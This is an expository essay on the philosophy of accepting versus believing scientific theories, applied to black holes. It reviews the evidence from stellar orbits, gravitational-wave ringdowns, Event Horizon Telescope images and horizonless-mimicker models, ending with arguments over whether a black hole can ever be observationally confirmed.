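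Eyesight is also a poor guide to which of the five claims to believe. An astronaut close to Sagittarius A* would see a dark patch against the stars, but philosophers could dispute whether that counts as observing a dark, compact mass. Physicists who believe claim 1 and doubt claim 5 can base their position on the orbit of the star S2, and do not need constructive empiricism.

### Whether acceptance is just belief

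The philosophers Simon Blackburn, Paul Horwich and S. Mitchell objected that what van Fraassen calls acceptance is just belief. As Dellsén sets out the argument, to believe something is only to be disposed to behave in certain ways. A person who accepts a theory in van Fraassen's sense uses it to predict, explain and plan exactly as a believer would, so adding "but I do not believe it" makes no difference. If so, nobody could accept a theory without believing it, and constructive empiricism would be incoherent.

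Maher (1990), in *Acceptance without Belief*, replies that van Fraassen identifies belief with subjective probability, a person's degree of confidence. The question is then whether a scientist who accepts a theory must think it highly probable, and Maher argues that they need not. He also thinks van Fraassen is wrong to require high confidence that the theory is empirically adequate. To see why this is plausible, suppose that a theory makes 1,000 independent predictions about observable things, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A scientist could sensibly rely on each prediction while thinking that the theory probably fails somewhere.

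Dellsén's reply starts from Cohen's definitions. He imagines Alyssa, an evolutionary biologist who uses Darwin's theory in all her work but cannot believe any of it because of her religious convictions. She accepts the theory without believing even its claims about observable things. Bertie does the same work but believes those claims. The two behave alike as scientists, but outside work Bertie will say that the theory's predictions are correct and Alyssa will not. Acceptance and belief therefore differ even for someone who defines both by behaviour.

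This keeps the distinction but gives up van Fraassen's definition, because acceptance no longer includes any belief. Dellsén therefore turns the dispute into one about what scientists should do. In his version, realists say that scientists should accept a theory only if the evidence supports its truth, while empiricists say that it is enough for the evidence to support the theory's empirical adequacy. He claims only that the empiricist position is coherent, not that it is correct.

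The objection is strongest against someone who relies on a theory everywhere and without reservation. Scientists rarely accept theories that way. An astronomer who uses the Kerr solution for some calculations and deliberately avoids it in others does not behave like someone who believes all of it.

### An astronomer with a rival model

Suppose an astronomer is analysing gravitational waves from the merger of two dark objects. The merged object vibrates briefly, like a struck bell, and the astronomer uses the Kerr solution to calculate its mass and spin from the vibrations. The astronomer also thinks that quantum effects remove the singularity, and is testing a rival model, like Masi's, in which such objects are balls of dark matter without horizons.

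| Claim | The astronomer's attitude | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dark, compact masses | Believes it and accepts it in all work | A basic mistake, such as a detector fault that imitated the signal, repeated across other cases |
| 2. Kerr outside | Believes that it holds within the measurement errors; accepts it when calculating mass and spin, but not when testing the rival | Vibrations that fit no Kerr mass and spin, once noise and nearby matter are ruled out |
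| 3. No surface, light trapped | Fairly confident; accepts it in routine work and leaves it open in the test | Repeated echoes from a surface, or a rival that predicts the signals better |
| 4. Exact event horizon | Undecided; lets the calculation assume it, since no measurable result depends on it | A well-tested theory of how black holes evaporate |
| 5. Singularity | Disbelieves it and never uses it as a premise | A well-tested theory of quantum gravity that keeps singularities |

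The astronomer pursues the rival model but does not believe or endorse it. A colleague who defended it in print and planned years of research around it would be endorsing it.

McKaughan and Elliott explain that accepting a claim includes accepting whatever one admits to be a logical consequence of it. Anyone who accepts the complete Kerr solution must therefore accept the singularity it contains. The astronomer can avoid accepting the singularity by accepting only claim 2, which describes the spacetime outside. Claim 2 does not imply claim 5 without further assumptions about the inside, and the astronomer rejects at least one of those.

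When testing the rival, the astronomer cannot assume claim 2, because that would settle the result in advance. Suppose the earlier part of the signal gives the mass and spin, from which the Kerr solution predicts vibrations at 250 hertz and the rival predicts 310 hertz. The astronomer measures 255 hertz, with a standard error of 15. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of such a measurement is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is its distance from the prediction in standard errors. Here d is 0.33 for Kerr and 3.67 for the rival, so the measurement is about e^6.67, or 790, times more probable under Kerr.

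If the astronomer had given the rival a 5 per cent chance and Kerr 95 per cent, the measurement would reduce the rival's chance to below 0.01 per cent, and it would be reasonable to stop pursuing this version. But the measurement gives no reason to change the attitude to claim 5. A model with a Kerr exterior and a tiny finite core also predicts 250 hertz, so the measurement is equally probable with or without a singularity.

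### One premise and many degrees of confidence

Astronomers who work together need common premises, but they do not need to be equally sure of them. A catalogue of black hole masses is much more useful if its compilers calculated every mass in the same way. Suppose that the harm from relying on the Kerr solution if it is wrong is four times the benefit if it is right. The threshold for relying on it is then 80 per cent, by the formula for the man with the gun. Colleagues who are 85, 95 and 99.9 per cent sure can all adopt it. One who is only 70 per cent sure may join them, because a shared premise makes results easier to check and combine. If this doubles the benefit, the threshold falls to 67 per cent. We can therefore infer little about each person's confidence from their agreement on a premise.

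Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid deciding how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey's advice suits a final report better than daily research, where somebody has to choose which equations to put into a computer program.

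In *Aims of Science Education in Light of Ideological Resistance and Epistemic Dissensus*, Chakravartty applies the distinction between acceptance and belief to schools. Scientists and philosophers who respect science still disagree about how literally to take its best theories. He therefore proposes that general science education should aim mainly for students to accept those theories, while leaving students free to believe them too. People could then rely on science in public and private decisions without first settling that disagreement.

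### Whether authors should believe what they publish

The philosophers Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2021 that a scientist may properly publish a main conclusion even if it is false, the total evidence does not support it and the scientist does not believe it. Their test is whether the conclusion would be justified if the scientist had only the new study, done by the field's standards, and the earlier work that the field expects people to consider. They argue that a field makes progress when its members explore competing ideas, many of which will be wrong. They apply this standard to papers for other specialists, not to advice for governments or the public.

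Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 that X-rays and gamma rays consist of neutral pairs of particles. In a private letter of 1910, he called the neutral pair the best model so far and added, "I have no right to claim more". Charles Barkla's experiments counted against the model, and in 1912 physicists found that X-rays diffract in crystals, as waves would. The dispute still helped physicists discover that the energy of X-rays matters, because Bragg and Barkla had used different energies and got conflicting results.

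In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter (2023) replies that authors should generally believe their central claims and what they write about their evidence. Authors who doubt a conclusion could still publish, but they would have to claim less, for example that the evidence favours the conclusion rather than that it is true. Readers cannot check most of what happens in a laboratory, so they have to trust that authors are sincere. Buckwalter thinks Bragg respected this norm by hedging his claims with phrases such as "almost surely".

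Bragg's case does not clearly support either side. In his 1908 letter to Nature, "almost surely" qualifies only the step from gamma rays to X-rays. He wrote of "experimental proof" that gamma rays are material, with little or no hedging. But he wrote the private letter two years later, so it does not show that he doubted the claim when he made it.

Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* distinguishes advocating a hypothesis from reporting evidence, which makes the two sides easier to reconcile. The biologist Greger Larson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that genetics and archaeology reveal that people domesticated dogs twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said, "If I was being bold, I'd say it's a 7 out of 10". Fleisher regards a claim like the one published in 2016 as advocacy, which invites other researchers to challenge it. But when scientists report the result of a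 DNA test, other researchers need to be able to trust it because they will add it to their own evidence. Dang and Bright's argument is persuasive for advocacy, and Buckwalter's for reports of evidence. Authors should hedge where readers might mistake one for the other.

Large collaborations pose a further problem for Buckwalter. The paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves had about a thousand authors, who probably weren't all equally confident in each of its claims. Buckwalter suggests that co-authors can weaken a central claim until they all agree with it. Another suggestion is that a group can believe or accept something even if some members do not. Weakening the claim is more useful in practice, since it is something co-authors can do when they disagree.

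In *Accepting our best scientific theories*, Park (2015) takes the stricter view that it is unethical to explain a phenomenon with a theory one does not believe. But a teacher who explains the tides with Newton's theory of gravity deceives nobody if the class knows that the theory is only approximate. Similarly, astronomers can calculate a black hole's spin from the Kerr solution without claiming to believe in singularities. A physicist who publishes a model of a black hole mimicker does not necessarily doubt that black holes exist.

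### Provisional and weakly supported

A claim is provisional if the people who hold it would revise it given new evidence. It is weakly supported if there is little evidence for it now. Early in an investigation a claim is often both, which may be why people confuse the two.

The measured mass of Sagittarius A* is very well supported but still provisional, because better instruments will probably change the last digits. Masi's balls of dark matter are provisional and, so far, weakly supported. One of Chamberlin's ruling theories could be weakly supported but not provisional, if the person who held it would never give it up.

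A person can be almost certain of a claim and still be open to changing their mind. Somebody who is 99.9 per cent sure of claim 1 gives it odds of 999 to 1. An observation that is 1,000 times more probable if the claim is false would reduce the odds to about even. A second, independent observation of the same strength would lower the claim's probability to about 0.1 per cent. Only somebody who started at exactly 100 per cent could never change their mind in this way.

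Van Fraassen lists some of his own beliefs, including that he had a father and that he wrote a book, and says that in some circumstances he would be right to give some of them up. His belief that he wrote a book is provisional in this sense, though he has excellent evidence for it.

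## What observations show about the objects

The stronger claims among the five have less evidence behind them. Astronomers have measured the dark masses of claim 1 in several independent ways. They have checked claim 2 to within a few per cent or a few tens of per cent, depending on the method. The main evidence for claim 3 is that nobody has found the heat that a surface should give off. No observation so far provides evidence for or against claim 5.

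### The star S2 and the mass it orbits

*Detection of the gravitational redshift in the orbit of the star S2* (Abuter, Amorim and colleagues, 2018) analyses 26 years of observations. In the 1990s astronomers could measure S2's position to about 4 thousandths of an arcsecond. By 2018 an instrument called GRAVITY, which combines the light of four large telescopes in Chile, was up to a hundred times more precise and could follow the star from one day to the next.

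In May 2018 S2 passed within 120 Earth–Sun distances of Sagittarius A*, at about 7,650 kilometres a second. Abuter and colleagues found that any spread-out mass inside the orbit makes up less than 0.35 to 1 per cent of the total, depending on how it is distributed. Later observations lowered this limit to 0.03 per cent.

The close passage also tested relativity. S2 was moving at 2.55 per cent of the speed of light, which makes its clock run slow and reddens its light slightly. The gravity of the central mass slows the clock by about the same amount again. Together the two effects should make S2 seem to recede faster than it does in Newton's physics, by

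(v/c)² × c = (0.0255)² × 300,000 km/s ≈ 195 km/s.

Abuter and colleagues measured 0.90 ± 0.09 on a scale where 0 is Newton's prediction and 1 is Einstein's. Half of the effect comes from special relativity, which nobody disputes here, so gravity's share is 0.80 ± 0.18 of the predicted amount. Their measured value varied between 0.85 and 1.09, depending on how much weight they gave to older, less reliable positions. They also warn that unseen heavy bodies near S2 could disturb its orbit. But *Relativistic redshift of the star S0-2 orbiting the Galactic center* (2019) reports that a second team measured the same star and got 0.88 ± 0.17. *Detection of the Schwarzschild precession in the orbit of the star S2* (2020) added the first measurement of the orbit's forward turning.

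Two further observations tie the mass located by S2's orbit to the radio source. First, the centre of the orbit and the radio source coincide to within a thousandth of an arcsecond. Second, nearby stars move at thousands of kilometres a second, but Mark Reid and Andreas Brunthaler found in 2004 that the radio source's own motion out of the plane of the Milky Way is at most a kilometre or two a second. Passing stars would make a light object move much faster, so the source itself must hold a good part of the mass.

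A swarm of dead stars could in principle be just as dark. About three million neutron stars would supply the mass. To match the flares described earlier, they would have to fit within 57 million kilometres, at an average density close to that of lead. They would move at up to a third of the speed of light. A rough calculation gives a collision every few minutes, so the swarm would destroy itself within decades.

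### Too heavy for a neutron star

For black holes of stellar mass, astronomers often argue by elimination. Many of these objects have an ordinary star in orbit round them, and the star's light shows how fast it moves towards us and away from us. If this speed swings by K either side of its average over a period P, Newton's laws give, for a circular orbit,

PK³/(2πG) = M³ sin³i/(M + m)²,

where M is the unseen mass, m the mass of the visible star and i the tilt of the orbit. The right-hand side is always smaller than M. The left-hand side, which astronomers can measure, is therefore a minimum for the unseen mass, whatever the tilt and however heavy the visible star. In the system V404 Cygni the period is 6.47 days and the speed swings by about 209 kilometres a second, so the unseen object has at least 6.1 solar masses. The mistaken claim about HR 6819 was weaker because it depended on an assumed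 mass for the visible star.

The object in V404 Cygni can't be an ordinary star, because an ordinary star of six solar masses would outshine its companion. *Astrophysical Black Holes in the Physical Universe* (Zhang, 2010) gives a limit of about 1.4 solar masses for a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star like the Sun. The object is well above both that limit and the limit for a neutron star.

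Nobody knows exactly how matter behaves in the core of a neutron star, but physicists can calculate an upper limit on the star's mass without knowing this. In 1974 Clifford Rhoades and Remo Ruffini derived a maximum of 3.2 solar masses by assuming that general relativity holds inside the star, that sound in its matter travels no faster than light, and that physicists understand matter up to roughly the density of an atomic nucleus. The heaviest neutron stars with well-measured masses have about two solar masses.

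Ruling out known kinds of object still leaves unknown kinds possible, and the visible star's orbit is far too wide to show how small the unseen object is. Gravitational waves give much tighter limits on size.

### Two bodies 350 kilometres apart

On 14 September 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded the signal GW150914. Over a fifth of a second its frequency climbed from 35 to 150 hertz in about eight cycles. Two bodies in orbit lose energy to gravitational waves, draw closer and go round faster, and the rate at which the frequency f rises gives a combination of their masses called the chirp mass:

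ℳ = (m₁m₂)^(3/5)/(m₁ + m₂)^(1/5) = (c³/G) [(5/96) π^(−8/3) f^(−11/3) df/dt]^(3/5).

Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, got about 30 solar masses from this formula. For a given chirp mass the total is smallest when the two bodies are equal, so the total was at least about 70 solar masses. The waves go through two cycles per orbit, so at 150 hertz the bodies were circling 75 times a second. Kepler's law then gives their separation:

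r = (GM/ω²)^(1/3) ≈ 350 kilometres, with ω = 2π × 75 per second.

The Schwarzschild radii of two bodies with this total mass add up to about 210 kilometres. Since the bodies had not yet touched, they could have been at most about 1.7 times as large as black holes of the same mass.

Two neutron stars would be far too light. A neutron star and a black hole could have the right chirp mass only if the black hole were very massive. A neutron star of three solar masses would need a black hole of about 950 solar masses, and the pair would merge when its waves had reached only about 5 hertz. Abbott and colleagues conclude that black holes are the only known objects that fit.

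The argument relies on general relativity's formula for the energy that gravitational waves carry off, but not on any assumption about horizons. *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* (2016) works through it for readers with a general physics background, and points out that the signal is visible in the filtered data without any model of its shape. The full analysis, which does use such models, gives 36 and 29 solar masses before the merger and 62 after it. The waves carried away the missing three solar masses as energy.

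### How a merged object rings

The vibrations of a merged object consist of several tones, each with its own frequency and rate of fading. If the object is a Kerr black hole, its mass and spin determine all of these frequencies and rates. Scientists can therefore calculate the mass and spin from one tone, then test whether the object is a Kerr black hole by checking whether further measurements match the predicted values.

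GW150914 was too faint for a strong test of this kind. On 14 January 2025, improved detectors recorded GW250114, which came from a very similar pair but stood out from the noise about three times as clearly. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025) found in *GW250114* that bodies of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses had merged into one of 62.7, with a spin 68 per cent of the maximum.

Emanuele Berti, Vitor Cardoso and Clifford Will published a convenient formula in 2006 for the main tone of a Kerr black hole:

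f ≈ (c³/2πGM) [1.525 − 1.157 (1 − χ)^0.129],

where χ is the spin as a fraction of the maximum. The expansion of the universe stretches the waves on their way here, so the merged object appears to have about 68 solar masses. The formula then predicts 249 hertz. Abac and colleagues measured 247 ± 6 hertz, using only the part of the signal from 3.5 milliseconds after its peak.

They also found a second tone, an overtone of almost the same frequency that fades about three times as fast. Two milliseconds after the peak, the data favour its presence with more than 99.99 per cent probability. To test the Kerr solution, they let the overtone's frequency differ from the value predicted by the black hole's mass and spin, as inferred from the main tone. The two frequencies agreed to within about 30 per cent. The overtone's rate of fading was too uncertain to provide a useful test.

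The 30 per cent test is loose, but *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025), a companion paper by the same collaborations, gives a much tighter result for the main tone. The tone's frequency is 2 per cent above the prediction, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. This analysis uses the entire signal, so it has to assume that general relativity holds until the merger. It also takes the strength of the tones from simulations of merging black holes.

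When 17 earlier signals were combined, their main tone seemed to fade about 16 per cent more slowly than general relativity predicts. The prediction was still just within the range the data allowed, and noise may have caused the discrepancy. In GW250114, the fading time is 1 per cent shorter than predicted, give or take 10 percentage points, so the hint of a discrepancy has not grown stronger.

The frequency result counts against Masi's balls of dark matter, whose calculated frequency is 24 per cent higher. The object in GW250114 rotates fast, so including rotation in the calculation might reduce the gap, but it would have to remove nearly all of the difference.

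The tones come mainly from the region where light can circle the object, at one and a half Schwarzschild radii if the object isn't rotating. A horizonless object small enough to fit well inside that region could start ringing in the same way, perhaps with faint echoes later. The ringing therefore supports claim 2 much more than claim 3.

### The area law

Hawking's theorem that the area of an event horizon cannot shrink also applies to mergers. The final black hole must have a larger area than the two original ones together. For a Kerr black hole the area is

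A = 8π(GM/c²)² [1 + √(1 − χ²)].

If we ignore the small spins of the original two black holes, their horizon areas add up to about 237,000 square kilometres. The final black hole's area is about 373,000 square kilometres, even though the merger radiated away three solar masses. The area theorem could have failed this test. With the same final spin, the total area would have shrunk if the merger had radiated more than about 16 solar masses, leaving a black hole of less than about 50.

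Those figures come from an analysis that fits the whole signal with general relativity, in which the theorem already holds. To avoid circular reasoning, Abac and colleagues calculated the initial area from data ending 14 milliseconds before the peak and the final area from the late ringing. They excluded everything in between, including the two loudest cycles. The area still increased, by 4.4 times the uncertainty. Similar analyses of GW150914 had found an increase of only about twice the uncertainty. The companion paper uses the whole signal with stronger assumptions and finds an increase of 4.8 times the uncertainty.

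However, the researchers calculated the areas rather than measuring them directly. They put the measured masses and spins into the Kerr formula, which assumes that the horizons exist. The formula would give the same area for a horizonless object with the same mass and spin. The result is good evidence that the merger obeyed general relativity even in the most violent part of the signal, which the analysis left out, but it doesn't show that claim 4 is true.

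### Images of M87* and Sagittarius A*

In his 2005 lectures, *Trust but verify*, Hughes insisted that the objects were still black hole candidates from a purely observational point of view. Testing them properly meant observing close to the horizon, and the horizon of Sagittarius A*, the candidate in the Milky Way, would have a radius of only about 10 millionths of an arcsecond on the sky. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes spread across the Earth, was built to see details nearly that small. Its first image, of the object M87* in the galaxy M87, appeared in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2019). An image of Sagittarius A* followed in 2022.

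General relativity predicts a dark disc, the shadow, against the glow of surrounding gas. Light aimed too close to a black hole spirals in. For a non-rotating one, the light that only just escapes first circles at one and a half Schwarzschild radii. Its path bends on the way out, so a distant observer sees the edge of the shadow further from the centre, at

b = √27 GM/c² ≈ 2.6 Schwarzschild radii.

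A black hole's rotation changes the average size of its shadow by only a few per cent. For Sagittarius A*, the mass and distance calculated from stellar orbits imply a shadow 53 millionths of an arcsecond across. The bright ring in the image is 51.8 ± 2.3 millionths of an arcsecond across.

The ring around M87* measures about 42 millionths of an arcsecond across. This was a weaker test of the Kerr solution, and more useful for settling the black hole's mass, because astronomers had not agreed on the mass beforehand. The motions of stars had implied a mass of about 6.2 billion Suns, which predicts a shadow 38 millionths of an arcsecond across, while the motions of gas had implied about 3.5 billion, which predicts 21.

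Even for Sagittarius A*, the close agreement is partly luck. The telescope detects glowing gas, and the ring need not lie exactly at the edge of the shadow. Samuel Gralla, Daniel Holz and Robert Wald showed in 2019 that the size of the dark area depends on where the gas shines. The collaboration therefore estimated the shadow's size by comparing the image with simulations of many different gas flows. Its estimate was 48.7 ± 7.0 microarcseconds, so allowing for the gas tripled the uncertainty. The test supports claim 2 to within about 15 per cent.

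A dark centre also doesn't prove the existence of a horizon. In 2016, Frédéric Vincent and colleagues calculated how Sagittarius A* would look if it were a boson star, a hypothetical ball of low-mass particles with no surface or horizon. With a suitable choice of spin and surrounding gas, the image closely resembled that of a Kerr black hole.

### Looking for heat from a surface

A surface should glow because it stops infalling gas and turns the gas's motion into heat. The glow should stand out most where the gas is thin, because thin gas radiates slowly and carries most of its energy inwards.

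In *Observational Constraints on Horizonless Compact Objects from Thermal Emission in AGNs* (2026), Oran, Broderick and Salehi looked for this glow in active galaxies. From a survey of 858, they selected the 104 whose centres shine at less than 1 per cent of the Eddington limit, the brightness at which the pressure of light would balance gravity. Gas in such dim centres should carry most of its energy inwards.

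They assume that a surface would give off half of the infalling gas's mass as energy, while the gas itself radiates about 1 per cent on the way in. A surface should therefore be about 50 times as bright as the gas. Its temperature would be

T = [50L/(4πσR²)]^(1/4),

where L is the power that the gas radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat, and R is the apparent radius. They take R to be that of a black hole's shadow. For the galaxy Centaurus A, with a central mass of about 59 million Suns and L about 1.7 × 10³⁶ watts, the formula gives roughly 155,000 kelvin. Such a surface would shine mostly in the extreme ultraviolet. Some of its light would be visible, and it would grow stronger towards higher frequencies.

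None of the 104 galaxies has a spectrum like that, and all grow fainter towards higher frequencies. The light of the gas could still hide a surface, which is harder to rule out. Oran and colleagues ruled one out only if at least three points in a galaxy's spectrum fell below the whole 95 per cent range of the prediction. By this standard they excluded a surface in 39 galaxies, or 38 per cent. Another 64 were borderline and one was too bright to tell. The borderline cases are not evidence for surfaces, and ultraviolet observations could probably decide most of them.

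The result does not depend strongly on the main assumptions. Because of the fourth root, the visible glow would fall by a factor of only 1.8 if the gas radiated 10 per cent of its mass instead of 1 per cent. A larger surface would be cooler but look brighter in visible light, until it was hundreds of times the size of a black hole. Radio images rule out a surface that large in 17 of the galaxies.

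Dust is a more serious difficulty. In 37 of the 39 excluded galaxies, the type of spectrum suggests that dust hides much of the centre from us, and it might also hide the glow of a surface. Dust that absorbed this glow would warm up and radiate in the infrared, so infrared measurements would make these exclusions much more convincing.

The same argument is stronger for Sagittarius A*, where astronomers can see through the dust in the near infrared. If 10⁻⁸ solar masses of gas landed on a surface each year and the gas gave off half its mass as energy, the surface would be at about 14,000 kelvin. In the near infrared, it would be about 300 times brighter than Sagittarius A* normally is, and still over a hundred times brighter with a tenth as much gas. Avery Broderick, Ramesh Narayan and others have made more careful versions of this calculation since 2006.

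In lighter objects, X-ray bursts are another sign of a surface. Gas that piles up on a neutron star can ignite in a nuclear explosion, which astronomers see as a burst lasting seconds to minutes. Narayan and Jeremy Heyl calculated in 2002 that most black hole candidates fed by a companion star should burst in the same way if they had surfaces. Astronomers have seen thousands of these bursts from neutron stars, but none from an object known to be too massive to be a neutron star.

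All these tests might miss a surface extremely close to the Schwarzschild radius. If the surface lies outside that radius by a small fraction ε of it, only a fraction of about 3.4ε of the light it emits outwards escapes, because gravity bends the rest back. For Sagittarius A*, a rough estimate suggests that a surface within about a thousandth of a millimetre of the radius could absorb energy for the age of the universe without reaching a steady glow. Oran and colleagues cite Vitor Cardoso and Paolo Pani among those who have explored such possibilities, but reply that ordinary gas would in many cases collect above the surface as an atmosphere and glow from higher up.

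Oran and colleagues say they use "event horizon" loosely, to include apparent horizons and objects that hide matter for cosmologically long times. Their study is therefore evidence for claim 3, but it cannot distinguish claim 3 from claim 4.

### Rival models of particular objects

In 2026 Valentina Crespi, Carlos Argüelles and colleagues proposed that the Milky Way has no black hole at its centre. In their model, Sagittarius A* is the dense core of a cloud of dark matter that extends through the galaxy. They found that this model fits the orbits of the star S2 and its neighbours about as well as a black hole model does.

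The dark matter particles in this model are fermions, which, like electrons, resist being packed into the same state. This resistance holds the core up. If gravity is not too strong, the radius of the core is

R ≈ 4.5ħ²/(G m^(8/3) M^(1/3)),

where m is the mass of one particle and M that of the core. Particles with a ninth of the electron's mass would form a core about 115 times as wide in radius as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, just small enough for S2 to pass outside it. Particles with six-tenths of the electron's mass would form one of about 15 Schwarzschild radii.

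The flares near Sagittarius A* set a tighter limit, because they put the whole mass within about four and a half Schwarzschild radii. Oppenheimer and Volkoff's 1939 calculation for neutrons, rescaled to other fermions, shows that a core much smaller than this would collapse into a black hole. A fermion core is therefore possible only if it is close to collapse or the flares have been misinterpreted. They may have been, since the limit assumes that they are blobs of gas on nearly circular orbits. Gas falling through the core would also collect at the centre and should glow there, much as it would on a surface.

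The proposal contradicts claims 3, 4 and 5, and also claim 2 close to the object. It depends on claim 1, because the core has to supply the same four million solar masses. A headline writer could fairly say that the Milky Way may have no central black hole, but not that its center may be empty.

Gravitational-wave signals can also have rival explanations. In 2021 Juan Calderón Bustillo and colleagues argued that the signal GW190521 came from two colliding boson stars instead of two black holes. Only about four cycles were detectable, so quite different models could fit the signal. The proposal conflicts with claims 3 to 5 for those two objects. It has little bearing on GW250114, because the detectors recorded that signal through the approach, the merger and the ringing.

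### The singularity

None of these observations tests claim 5, because stars, gas and gravitational waves respond to spacetime outside the object. Zhang points out that, by George Birkhoff's theorem, the gravity outside a spherical body is the same whether its mass sits at a central point or is spread through the interior. Zhang therefore distinguishes a "mathematical" black hole, with all its mass at the singularity, from a "physical" one, whose mass need only be inside the horizon. Every observed object could be physical in this sense.

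Zhang argues that no astrophysical black hole can yet contain matter at a singularity, because the matter would take forever to get there by an outside observer's clock. This conclusion depends on how one extends the outside clock across the horizon, and relativity allows more than one way. In a black hole of one solar mass, the fall from the horizon to the singularity takes microseconds by the matter's own clock. No observation can check either calculation.

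## Whether any observation could confirm a black hole

A mimicker can look the same as a black hole from far away if its surface lies close enough to where a horizon would be. In *On the impossibility of observational confirmation of black holes* (2026), the physicist Thiago Bergamaschi concludes from this that no observation will ever confirm that a black hole exists.

### Bergamaschi's argument

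The argument has four premises:

1. A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape to infinitely distant places, so it must have an exact event horizon.
2. An object without a horizon could have a radius of r₊(1 + ε), where r₊ is the radius of the black hole's horizon and ε is as small as one likes.
3. Every observation lasts a finite time and has limited precision.
4. If ε is small enough, no such observation can distinguish the object from a black hole.

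It follows that observations can only lower the largest value that ε might have. They can rule out particular mimickers, but others always remain.

Cardoso, Crispino and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Light rings as observational evidence for event horizons* that incontrovertible proof of black holes would probably require detecting Hawking radiation. Bergamaschi replies that even detecting it would not be proof, because a collapsing object that never forms a horizon can give off much the same radiation.

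Part of Bergamaschi's complaint is about wording. The 2016 paper on the first gravitational-wave signal said that it "demonstrates the existence" of black holes heavier than about 25 Suns, and Bergamaschi thinks the paper should have claimed only that the signal was consistent with them. Bergamaschi calls the evidence for the candidates compelling and does not deny that black holes exist.

### The closeness parameter and light rings

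Physicists call ε the closeness parameter. For an object that doesn't rotate, r₊ is the Schwarzschild radius, so ε is the height of the surface above that radius, divided by the radius. A typical neutron star has an ε of about 2.

Light can travel in a circle at one and a half Schwarzschild radii, an orbit physicists call a light ring. The orbit is unstable, so around an object of 60 solar masses, a ray that starts slightly off the circle gets 2.7 times as far from it every 1.5 milliseconds. Gravitational waves leaking from the light ring produce the vibrations that follow a merger.

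An object with an ε below 0.5 has its surface inside the light ring, so it can vibrate like a black hole at first. Cardoso and Pani (2019), in *Testing the nature of dark compact objects*, calculate that if ε is below about 0.019, these first vibrations fade to 5 per cent of their original strength before any wave can travel from the light ring to the surface and back. Until a wave completes that trip, a detector would record exactly what it would record from a black hole.

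### How long an echo takes

Waves that reflect off the surface return to the light ring, where some escape and the rest fall back in. A distant detector would record a series of weakening echoes. The delay between them follows from the speed of light near the object. For a ray moving straight in or out of an object that doesn't rotate, a distant observer's clock gives

dr/dt = c(1 − R/r),

where R is the Schwarzschild radius. Close to R the ray seems to crawl. Adding up the time from the light ring to the surface and back gives, for small ε,

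Δt ≈ (2R/c) [ln(1/ε) − 0.19].

For 60 solar masses, R is 177 kilometres and 2R/c is 1.18 milliseconds. An ε of 10⁻¹¹ gives a logarithm of 25.3 and a delay of 30 milliseconds, while an ε of 10⁻⁴⁰ gives a logarithm of 92.1 and a delay of 109 milliseconds.

| ε | Height of the surface above R | Delay | What the value marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 km | 0 ms | The surface is at the light ring |
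| 0.125 | 22 km | 2.1 ms | The limit for a ball of ordinary fluid |
| 0.019 | 3.4 km | 4.4 ms | The first vibrations fade before an echo returns |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0018 mm | 30 ms | The gap is about as long as a bacterium |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 109 ms | The gap is about one Planck length |

This slow growth weakens Bergamaschi's fourth premise. Between the last two rows, the gap shrinks by a factor of 10²⁹, but the echo arrives less than a tenth of a second later. For the echo to be delayed by a year, 1/ε would need more than 11 billion digits. The gap would be so far below the Planck length that it may have no physical meaning. If the surface reflects waves well, an observer needs only a fraction of a second of data to test for a surface with a Planck-length gap.

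The echo must also be loud enough to detect, and this requirement supports Bergamaschi more. Abedi (2026), in *The window that survives*, models a rotating object like the one that GW150914 left behind, with a surface one Planck length outside the would-be horizon. Rotation and a stricter way of measuring the gap lengthen the echo's delay to 0.298 seconds. The model's surface absorbs most of what hits it, so the first reflection would reach only about 4 per cent of the merger's peak strength even if nothing else weakened it, and a surface that absorbed everything would return no echo.

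Abedi and others reported tentative signs of echoes in the first mergers that LIGO detected. Other analyses found little or no evidence, and Abedi now writes that researchers generally agree no one has conclusively detected echoes. A search of 47 signals limited the strength of any echoes from this kind of absorbing surface to less than 40 per cent of the original prediction.

### Matter falling onto a mimicker

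The second premise lets ε be as small as one likes, which is geometrically unobjectionable. Theorists have become good at designing mimickers. Gambino (2026), in *From Quantum Amplitudes to Spacetime Geometry*, constructs objects without horizons that reproduce the detailed shape of the gravitational field around a Kerr black hole. It is much harder to explain how an object with a tiny ε survives when something falls on it.

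If a mass m lands on an object of mass M, the Schwarzschild radius grows by the fraction m/M. If this is more than ε and the surface stays where it was, the surface is now inside the Schwarzschild radius, where general relativity allows nothing to hold it up. For a gap of one Planck length, the fatal mass is

m = c²ℓ/(2G) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms,

where ℓ is the Planck length. This is about eleven millionths of a gram, however heavy the object is. Sagittarius A* takes in something like 6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of gas a second.

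*Instability of exotic compact objects and its implications for gravitational-wave echoes* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) calculates this more carefully for a merger of two equal masses. The waves falling inwards carry about 1 per cent of the total mass. If the surface stays still and ε is less than 0.0056, an event horizon encloses it before any echo can get out. A full series of echoes requires ε above about 0.0125. For 60 solar masses, the delay is then about five milliseconds, so the first echo arrives when the original vibrations have barely faded.

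A mimicker could avoid this by expanding. But an event horizon starts to grow before the matter that enlarges it arrives, so the mimicker's surface would have to start moving outwards before the waves reached it, by an amount that depended on their energy. Chen and colleagues find this unnatural but don't rule it out, because some physicists have proposed that influences near a horizon can act at a distance. Chen and colleagues' calculation also treats the waves as perfectly round shells and ignores the gravity of the reflected ones.

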